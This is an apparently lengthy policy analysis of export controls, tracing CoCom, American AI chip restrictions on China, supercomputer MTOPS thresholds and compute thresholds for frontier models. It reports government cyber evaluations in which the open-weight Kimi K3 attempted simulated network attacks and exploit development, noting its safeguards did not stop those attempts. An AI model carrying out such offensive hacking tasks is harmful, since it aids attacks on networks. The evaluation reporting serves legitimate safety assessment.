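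*Hard Then, Harder Now* draws three lessons from this history: lists of controlled goods grow, leaks persist, and allies resist. It attributes the Soviet lag mainly to an economy that couldn't use the technology its spies brought home. Factory managers had quotas to meet and no reason to risk them on new equipment. In one chemical plant, managers made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Galeev and Sastry describe much of the same history, including the leaks, and conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked".

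These accounts disagree mainly about how much of the Soviet lag in computing the embargo caused, which depends on how Soviet computing would have developed without it. Soviet managers would presumably have been just as slow to adopt new machines. But Galeev and Sastry also describe archives in which a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all sought the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another. Without CoCom, each of them could have ordered one, with spare parts and a visiting engineer. Some of the waste that looks like a fault of the Soviet system therefore came from scarcity, which CoCom partly caused. The embargo probably widened the lag, though nobody has shown by how many years.

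Of the three lessons, the one about growing lists has the weakest support. CoCom's list shrank in the 1960s and grew again because of a war in Afghanistan and because politicians in Washington didn't want to look soft. That suggests lists grow in crises, and that members can cut them when relations improve. The evidence on leaks and allies is much better. Still, by the time Soviet engineers had copied smuggled samples, Western factories had moved on, so a leaky embargo could deny a steady supply of an item even when it failed to keep the item out.

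### AI chips for China

When the United States started controlling AI chips, it had a product better suited to controls than those CoCom restricted, but its allies were in a worse position to cooperate. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China supplies most of the world's graphite, gallium and germanium, and has restricted their export in retaliation. It also has companies that compete on world markets and absorb foreign technology well.

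Few products are as hard to get from another supplier as advanced AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build, and two South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory. Other essential equipment comes from Japan. Only a few governments, all easy to identify, therefore had to join the export controls.

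In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for sending China chips above certain performance limits, or the equipment to make them. This barred Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections between chips that kept them below the limits. Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024. One expert estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 H800s to do the training that an American company did with 1,000 H100s, which made the work more expensive but still possible.

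BIS revised the limits in October 2023, keeping the licence requirement but aiming to close the loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). It also extended licensing to 43 more countries, some of which had started importing suspicious numbers of chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, designed to comply with the new limits. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts Chinese imports of H20s at almost $18 billion, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before Washington required licences for that chip too in April 2025. By August the administration had reversed course, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself.

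Gregory Allen, an industry analyst, remarked that people look for loopholes every day, while the American government had shown that it could manage "one update per year". Chinese chipmakers also benefited from the allies' timing. The United States announced its controls before the Netherlands and Japan had theirs ready, and Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile ASML's older lithography machines. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, then used such machines to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei, and later 5-nanometre ones, although it got fewer usable chips per batch than TSMC does. South Korea never passed a law of its own. American officials also gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers for their factories in China, because they valued the coalition more than a complete embargo.

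### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates. The first, with a median of 530,000, added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate channels, including $2.5 billion of hardware in a case against employees of the server maker Supermicro, and corrected for false allegations and undetected cases. The second, with a median of 700,000, multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each seemed to sell.

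That agreement is a little less reassuring than it looks, because both methods rely on some of the same journalism and on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. Nobody knows whether 10 percent or 80 percent of cases come to light. Other estimates are somewhat lower but overlap with these. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying stocks of around 100,000 H100s, and called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Trade statistics are a cruder check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

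Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. A Chinese developer could train a model over the internet on chips owned by a data centre in Malaysia, which the analyst Emily Weinstein called "totally legal" in 2023. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, roughly an eighth of the world's total. Most of it comes from Chinese-made chips and machines rented abroad.

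### The decision to sell H200s

In January 2026 the Commerce Department opened a legal route for exporting a much better chip, the Nvidia H200, to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Exporters had to certify that American customers would face no delays, and total sales of a chip to China could not exceed half of what the exporter had shipped for use in the United States. A laboratory in the United States had to test each shipment, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

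The argument for selling depends on foreign availability. If Chinese companies can get chips from Huawei or a smuggler, an American ban mostly loses Nvidia the sale and gives Huawei a customer. The argument against is that the H200 was far better than anything China could make in quantity, so selling it would relieve a shortage.

Later events didn't properly test either argument, because Beijing didn't want many of the chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Yet in July he told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August the Financial Times found that ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies,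 had each received about 10,000 of the 100,000 H200s that Washington would let each buy. Together, their chips equal about 3 percent of Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled computing power.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the remaining chips outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers. They suggested Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, and the January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in third countries. Hong Kong therefore seems to be one of the few places where both governments would let the companies put the chips.

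### The November 2026 rule on remote use

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers rented chips. Since 19 November an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies to later changes, so an operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before it starts serving large Chinese ones. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see, are exempt.

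Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. The January rule's ceiling is 21,000 units per chip, so about 570 chips at that ceiling reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer between several small sites. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

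The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting conditions. It makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use foreign factories, and it formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. Commerce warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. European governments reacted badly to similar pressure in 1982, even though the Soviet threat gave them a reason to tolerate it. None of the five countries faces a similar threat.

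Weinstein had publicly described the rental route three years before BIS restricted it. The department had also promised in May 2025 to replace the Diffusion Rule, 18 months before this replacement appeared. In the meantime, exporters already needed a licence to send chips to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operated, as BIS (2026) reminded them in guidance of 31 May, but those companies could still rent chips in other companies' data centres.

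### What the chip controls have achieved

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI traces 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. The controls don't explain the whole gap, because the five American companies that owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 would have outspent their Chinese competitors anyway. But black-market resellers can charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which shows that Chinese companies wanted more chips than they could buy legally.

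China's own chip industry has also grown less than its publicity suggests. Its output can be small even if, as James (2026) argues in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Nvidia arrived too late because domestic chips had already cornered the Chinese market. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Chinese companies could import fast memory in bulk for two years before BIS added it to its controls in December 2024. On these figures, controls on memory and manufacturing equipment probably constrain Huawei more than controls on finished chips, because Huawei can't get round them by designing a better chip.

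People who think the controls are failing point to what Chinese companies have achieved under them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's with far fewer and less advanced chips, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value. A shortage of advanced chips had pushed Chinese programmers to write more efficient code and to link large numbers of weaker chips together. *Hard Then, Harder Now* suggests that the controls may therefore be improving the adversary's technology. Huawei has built a research centre for chipmaking equipment with 30,000 staff, many of them recruited from the foreign companies that lead the field, and the Chinese state has put $50 billion into the latest phase of a fund for the industry.

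The argument from DeepSeek is weaker than it seemed at the time. Efficient methods are more useful to those with more chips, and they spread to American laboratories, which have more. The investment in domestic chips is a more serious objection. If it produces a full Chinese supply chain in the 2030s, the United States will have lost both its customer and its leverage, and the restriction will have defeated its own purpose after working for a decade. China would probably have tried to build its own chips even without the controls, as its refusal of most of the H200s suggests. It's too early to tell whether it would have tried as hard, a question Bown also raised about Huawei and ZTE. For now the controls have limited how many chips China can get, much as CoCom limited the supply of earlier technologies, and the data showing this are far better than they were for CoCom.

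### Testing the models

An official considering a restriction on frontier models, rather than on the chips used to build them, needs to know who else can supply a comparable model. Very few suppliers will be able to for the foreseeable future. By Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, keeping up with the best developers costs 2 to 3.5 times as much every year as it did the year before, and about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier systems is in the hands of two countries. The main alternative supplier to the United States is China, its rival, so an agreement among allies to restrict models would accomplish much less than it does for chips.

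Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that finished the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, on 16 July 2026. A week later, the British and American government institutes that test AI models published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model.

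The institutes also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The most serious kind of success lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

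These results are preliminary, and the overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone. But the models rank in the same order on both tests, and the difference of 20 to 0 is too large to blame on a small sample. Kimi K3 is useful against a weakly defended network but poor at the hardest work, which is where a state's hackers would most want help.

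AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with the closed model that performs about as well, then counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four months behind on a set of 70 short hacking tasks, where it matched a closed model from February, and seven months behind on long simulated attacks, where it matched one from November 2025. AISI trusts the simulation results less because it has fewer simulations. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI also warns that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and that open models may not repeat them on the same schedule.

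Later and broader comparisons disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 could solve some long hacking scenarios that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved them in early 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence measured the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying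 could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

A gap in percentage scores doesn't convert neatly into months. As the leading models approach the top score on a test, the gap shrinks even if the followers still need just as long to catch up. The AISI figure is more useful for a decision about hacking because it measures that task and is given in months, the unit officials have to plan in.

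Chinese developers may, however, depend on American models for some of their progress through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. This takes only ordinary customer access. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the White House science adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggested that distillation might also explain the poor results on exploits. Hosted models refuse most requests to write exploits, so their answers would teach a copy little about them. If the accusation, which is so far unproven, is right, tighter limits on access would widen the gap somewhat.

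### A gap of months and a rule that takes months

Suppose an American company releases a model with a dangerous new ability, and a Chinese open-weight model with the same ability follows G months later. If a restriction takes W months to write and bring into force, it denies the rival that ability for only G minus W months, or not at all if W is larger than G.

| Time until the restriction applies | Gap of 4 months | Gap of 7 months | Gap of 9 months |
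|---|---|---|---|
| A few days | 4 months of denial | 7 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | none | 1 month | 3 months |
| 12 months | none | none | none |
| 18 months | none | none | none |

BIS took about a year to respond to Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips and 18 months to replace the Diffusion Rule. At that speed, a rule about one model would take effect after anyone in the world could download an equivalent. An is-informed letter or a direct order to a developer can arrive in days, which is much of its appeal. Even then, an equivalent would be available to download in about half a year, unless the Chinese developers stall.

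A standing rule works better because officials write it once and it covers each new model from the day of release. The rival then stays G months behind for as long as the gap lasts. Officials who test a model before release can also start work early, so part of W passes before the rival could have used the model.

A half-year gap can still be useful. AISI describes it as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair their weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. This works only if defenders have that access, and many of the networks that need protecting belong to allies or foreign companies. If a restriction cuts them off along with the rival, they can't use those months to prepare.

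The calculation assumes that the open model can replace the closed one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it at scale takes a lot of hardware, which China is short of because of the chip controls. A state agency that wants to run thousands of attacks at once might therefore gain less from the free weights than one would expect from the model's benchmark scores. A small criminal group would need far fewer machines and can rent them almost anywhere.

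## Set the performance threshold and keep it current

A standing rule that covers each new model from the day of its release must state which models it covers, and officials usually do this with a threshold. They have used thresholds longest for supercomputers. American officials raised the supercomputer threshold almost a thousandfold in ten years, and critics attacked them for raising it both too slowly and too fast.

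### The 1984 agreement with Japan

The American company Cray Research began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and for several years nearly all of them came from the United States. Japanese companies caught up in the early 1980s, so the US government could no longer decide alone who got one. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate supercomputer sales to other countries, including non-communist ones that CoCom's rules didn't cover.

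The agreement had no published threshold. For its first seven years, the two governments listed the ten or so fastest computers by name and controlled new machines that exceeded 100 million calculations per second. The Commerce Department settled the terms of each sale informally with the few companies concerned. A buyer might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance, checks on what the machine had run, or limits on who could use it.

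According to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998), this worked until the mid to late 1980s because the machines were large, makers built few of them, and buyers needed the maker's support for a long time. American companies complained that Japan enforced the rules less strictly. They also found licensing decisions arbitrary because nobody outside the governments could read the rules.

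In 1988 Congress required the Commerce Department to publish a definition of a supercomputer. The department first proposed a threshold of 160 million calculations per second, the peak speed of the twelve-year-old Cray-1. In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced their list of named machines with a threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

MTOPS is a computer's peak rate of calculation, assuming that no part ever waits for data. CoCom had adopted the formula in 1990. It gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers, so a 32-bit operation counts two thirds as much as a 64-bit one. It leaves out how fast the machine fetches data from memory and how fast its processors exchange results, although speed on many real problems depends on both.

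By 1993 ordinary engineering workstations had passed 195 MTOPS. According to *Building on the Basics*, an employee of Silicon Graphics, which made such workstations, challenged President Clinton about this when he visited the company. His administration proposed a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would go no higher than 1,500, and the United States adopted that figure in February 1994.

### A floor and a ceiling

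The Commerce and Defense departments then commissioned *Building on the Basics* to find out where to set the threshold. Seymour Goodman and his two co-authors looked for a range of values that satisfied all three premises behind the controls.

They started with a floor, the performance level below which controls would not be effective. They considered a machine's power, size, and ease of upgrading, how many had been sold, how many kinds of dealer sold it, and the price of the cheapest version. They estimated that a computer could no longer be controlled about two years after it came on the market, when the first owners began reselling it and the maker lost track of it. In mid-1995 this put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

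The ceiling was the computing power that important military applications need, because a higher threshold would release the machines that make them possible. The study found one group of applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, mostly weapons research and design. Another group started at about 10,000 and included battlefield surveillance, defence against anti-ship missiles, and weather forecasts precise enough for military operations. Officials could therefore choose any threshold between the floor and the ceiling, depending on how cautious they wanted to be.

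The authors also forecast how fast the floor would rise:

| Date | Floor (MTOPS) | Can a threshold protect the work at 7,000? | Can it protect the work at 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | about 7,500 | No | Yes |
| Before 2000 | over 16,000 | No | No |

Once the floor has passed the ceiling, no threshold works, because a low one burdens exporters without denying the rival anything and a high one leaves the military work unprotected. On these forecasts, the floor would pass the first group of applications within about two years and the second by about 1998. The study therefore recommended a review at least every twelve months. It also suggested that most military computing probably already ran on machines whose export nobody could control, or would by the end of the decade.

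Their method assumes that performance matters most for the military work and that one number can measure it. They stated both assumptions and warned that they had only three months for the whole study and couldn't review the applications comprehensively.

### Four tiers of countries

In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced the single threshold with four tiers of countries.

| Tier | Countries | Computers that needed a licence |
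|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and others | None |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 for military buyers, above 7,000 for civilians |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and others | Sales essentially prohibited |

The tier 3 civilian threshold matched the start of the first group of applications in the Stanford study. The military threshold of 2,000 was well below the floor, at a level where control was impossible according to the study. When GAO asked officials how they had arrived at 2,000, they could neither explain it nor show any documents. A lower military threshold makes sense if sellers can tell military buyers from civilian ones, but in China, where many state companies had close ties to the army, sellers often couldn't.

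Approved licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sold 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences.

Some computers reached the places the controls were meant to keep them from. Washington had refused several exports for nuclear work, but Russia obtained 16 IBM computers (17 by GAO's count) for the laboratory at Sarov where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a guide for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), Washington first demanded the machines back, but after two years of negotiation it let Russia move them to a new commercial computing centre, also in Sarov.

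In the second case, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a weapons research institute of the Chinese army in Changsha. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

Neither case shows that the 1996 thresholds were too high, since both sales apparently broke the existing rules. It's unclear how much the Russian weapons designers gained. The Energy Department concluded in 1998 that fast computers would help Russia's nuclear programme less than others, because Russia already had plenty of test data. They would help China's programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their May 1998 tests, and a state with a first, simple bomb design needed only personal computers.

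The House of Representatives' Select Committee on China made a similar point about conventional weapons. It said China also needed software, weapons test data and disciplined production to get the full benefit of imported computers.

### The notice rules in the 1998 defence act

Congress reacted to the Russian and Chinese cases in the defence authorisation act for 1998, which it passed in November 1997. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce, Defense, State and Energy had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to visit every such computer after delivery. The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold only by sending Congress a justification and waiting six months.

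William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave an early account of the results at a September 1998 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). He said the agencies objected to about 15 or 16 percent of notices. Many of the resulting licence applications lacked enough information, so his staff returned them, and companies often gave up.

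Reinsch valued the visits but objected to having to make all of them. A six-week trip to inspect 20 machines could cost $30,000 to $40,000, and the manufacturer's engineers might have repaired some of those machines two weeks before. The inspectors could confirm where a computer was but had more trouble finding out what it was used for. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers that had since fallen below the performance threshold for controls.

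The rules also did not require anyone to report an upgrade if each added processor was below 2,000. *Concerns Over High Performance* describes a Defense Department warning that a buyer could order a machine below the 7,000 threshold and add such processors later.

### The dispute over evidence

GAO objected to the reasoning behind the 1996 thresholds on two grounds. First, it found that *Building on the Basics* had asserted without evidence that computers were uncontrollable. For example, the study said that controlling leaks cost too much but never calculated the cost, and its estimates of the number of machines at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. Second, the departments had asked for an assessment of what countries such as China could do with the computers, but the study covered only American uses.

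Goodman accepted the second criticism. He told GAO that the government's data were too poor for such an assessment and that his study had recommended collecting better data. His 1998 study still listed the question as open. The Defense Department insisted that it had considered the threat in 1995. GAO's Harold Johnson told the senators that considering something can mean thinking about it for 30 seconds and moving on, and that his staff had found no written analysis.

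Reinsch defended the first point. He said companies had provided a good deal of sales data in confidence, so it couldn't be printed. But his main complaint was that GAO had asked the wrong question. GAO had looked for foreign suppliers and found few: three Japanese companies, a German one with a handful of sales to tier 3 countries, and a British one that sold only within the European Union. American exporters reported losing no sales to any of them in tier 3 countries. Reinsch conceded all this but thought what mattered was whether officials could keep track of American machines once companies had sold thousands of them in countries that didn't police resale.

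He was probably right about that. A second-hand American computer in Europe is not evidence of foreign supply, but it can still end up in Changsha. GAO was right about the paperwork, and in 1999 it found that the President's report justifying the next increase still implied more foreign supply than the evidence supported. Reinsch also admitted that the administration had asked what it could control before it looked at the danger. An official who works in that order knows the lowest threshold that can be enforced but not the highest that is safe, and so can't tell when the first has risen above the second.

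### Chasing the computer industry

From 1996 the thresholds below are those for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries. The separate military threshold ended in August 2000.

| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| February 2000 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.3 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
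| 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

Altogether this is a 974-fold increase, or almost ten doublings in ten years. At the rate Reinsch quoted for chips, a doubling every eighteen months, performance would have grown only about a hundredfold. Much of the remaining factor of ten probably came from manufacturers putting more processors into each machine.

The threshold stayed at 7,000 for four years, then rose 27-fold over the next two. Waiting periods added to the delay. If ordinary computers double in speed every year, a threshold that takes six months to come into force is about 30 percent too low on its first day.

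Even the later increases did not account for clustering. By 1999 engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, compared with the new threshold of 28,000 for a single machine in August 2000. Each computer in such a cluster could be bought without a licence, so the control no longer limited what a determined laboratory could build. GAO concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective and that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure.

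Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule the work by hand. But they also said that people in China and India knew how to build them. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls altogether, and kept them only because the 1998 act required it.

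The next increase may have gone too far. The Bush administration chose 190,000 MTOPS because it expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to be widely available. IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions* reported that only one of ten manufacturers had such a machine when GAO checked. GAO called the decision premature. Officials who raise a threshold in advance have to rely on forecasts, and this forecast came from the industry that wanted the increase.

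By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Exporting the faster ones to a civilian buyer in Moscow would have required a licence as late as January 2000.

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure that gives more weight to specialised machines, and set the threshold at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) criticised officials once more for not documenting how they chose the threshold. Of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with strict conditions since 2002, 28 could now go to countries such as China without a licence. The Defense Department replied that military uses were too numerous and changed too fast to list them all. GAO answered that a computer too old for the American military might still be useful to a rival military.

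### What refusal led to in India and China

Officials and industry often cite India's PARAM computers as proof that refusing a sale creates a competitor. In the 1980s India asked for a powerful Cray supercomputer, and after long negotiations Washington agreed to sell only a weaker model, for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government set up a centre to build its own, and the first PARAM was presented in 1991. The refusal probably did cause this programme, since the government asked the centre to replace what India couldn't import.

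But the PARAM always depended on foreign processors. The first one ran on British processors, and GAO reported in 1998 that the series used American ones. Energy Department officials believed that the PARAM performed at about 2,000 MTOPS, although India didn't let them test it. By then, an Indian civilian could buy an American machine of 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The restriction had therefore led India to build a machine slower than those it could soon buy, but still within the range useful for its nuclear weapons programme. India could do this mostly because the controls on whole machines left the trade in ordinary processors open.

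China's Sunway TaihuLight is a weaker example. In 2015 the Commerce Department refused to let Intel supply more processors for Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the fastest in the world, because it believed the machine's operators were doing nuclear weapons work. In June 2016 TaihuLight, which used a processor designed in China, became the fastest. It was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2, and many people concluded that the refusal had backfired.

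The dates don't support this. Designing a processor and building a machine of that size takes several years, and only fourteen months had passed. The designers came from a different institution, which had already built a supercomputer with its own Chinese processors in 2011. The refusal did affect Tianhe-2, whose owners had planned to upgrade it in 2015 but finished around 2018, with Chinese accelerator chips in place of Intel's. They presented that chip design publicly only three months after the refusal became known, so they must have started on it earlier. The refusal seems to have delayed one machine by two or three years and given Chinese engineers a stronger reason to finish a replacement they had already begun.

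### Counting training operations

For frontier AI, the usual threshold is 10^26 operations of training compute. A US executive order introduced it in October 2023, and later rules and laws adopted it. Unlike MTOPS, it counts the total operations used to train a model, so developers can't evade it by linking many slow computers instead of using a few fast ones.

A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. A model's parameters are its individual weights, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to adjust the weights, so:

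training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek built R1 from its V3 model, which used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so reaching 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 of them. That is far beyond a university or a criminal gang, but it is only about one percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China can use. Much of that capacity is busy with other work, but Chinese companies may still be able to reach 10^26.

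When the order appeared, no known model had passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI put GPT-4, the strongest model of that year, at about 2 × 10^25. By mid-2025 it had counted more than 30 models above 10^25, and it estimated that xAI's Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10^26. Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so there is no exact count for late 2026, but a reasonable guess is between ten and several dozen models above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. If the largest training runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year, they now use several times 10^27, far above the 2023 threshold.

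### What the count misses

Developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of performance. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount required halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, a developer in October 2026 could use about 4 × 10^24 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 three years earlier. The fastest rate in the range would bring the requirement below 10^24, and the slowest would bring it to 1.7 × 10^25. Even at the slowest rate, a threshold of 10^26 would be six times too high to catch the same ability. These estimates come from tests of how well models predict text, so they may not hold for hacking or biology.

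Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, can also change a model more than its cost would suggest. DeepSeek said this stage cost $294,000 for R1, compared with roughly $5.6 million for the final training run of V3. Yet reinforcement learning turned V3 into a rival to OpenAI's models. Some developers have since spent far more on this stage, and a rule that counts only the first stage of training would miss all of that spending.

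Distillation goes further, because the new model benefits from compute that someone else used to train a stronger one. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues further trained an existing open-weight model on 1,000 worked answers, most of them from a stronger model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or at most about 3 × 10^19 operations. The resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. A regulator could add the stronger model's training compute to the new model's total, but would have to know which stronger model was used.

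A training-compute threshold doesn't count computing power used at run time. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, and 87.5 percent when it used about 172 times as much computing power per task. The training compute was the same both times. The chip controls had a similar gap. According to *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, the permitted H20 was 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at running trained models.

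More capable models also do not always use more training compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model.

### A floor and a ceiling for models

Goodman's method still applies to restrictions on models, but the bounds move differently. The floor is whatever a rival can already download or train, and it rises with every new open-weight release. The ceiling is the least compute that can produce the dangerous ability. A nuclear weapon simulation needs roughly the same arithmetic every year, so the supercomputer ceiling stayed fairly constant while the floor rose towards it. With training compute, the ceiling also falls, because of the same efficiency gains that make the 10^26 threshold obsolete. The two will therefore cross sooner, and an official who raises the threshold to keep up with the industry, as Washington did with MTOPS, may be moving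 it further from the level at which the dangerous ability appears.

The regulator could instead lower the threshold. To keep covering what 10^26 covered in 2023, she would have to lower it to around 4 × 10^24, and would then regulate dozens of models that anyone can already copy.

Another option is a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect this to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Officials would avoid the six-month waits and the arguments over each increase. But a developer would need to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they keep secret. The threshold would also drop older models as the frontier advances, whether or not they had become less dangerous. GAO made the same objection about old computers.

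Capability tests measure the danger directly. A rule restricting any model that completes the 32-step simulated network attack in at least half its attempts would have covered the best closed models in July 2026, but not Kimi K3. When an open-weight model passes the same mark, the official can see that the threshold has stopped working and either choose a harder task or end the restriction. A compute threshold would not show her this.

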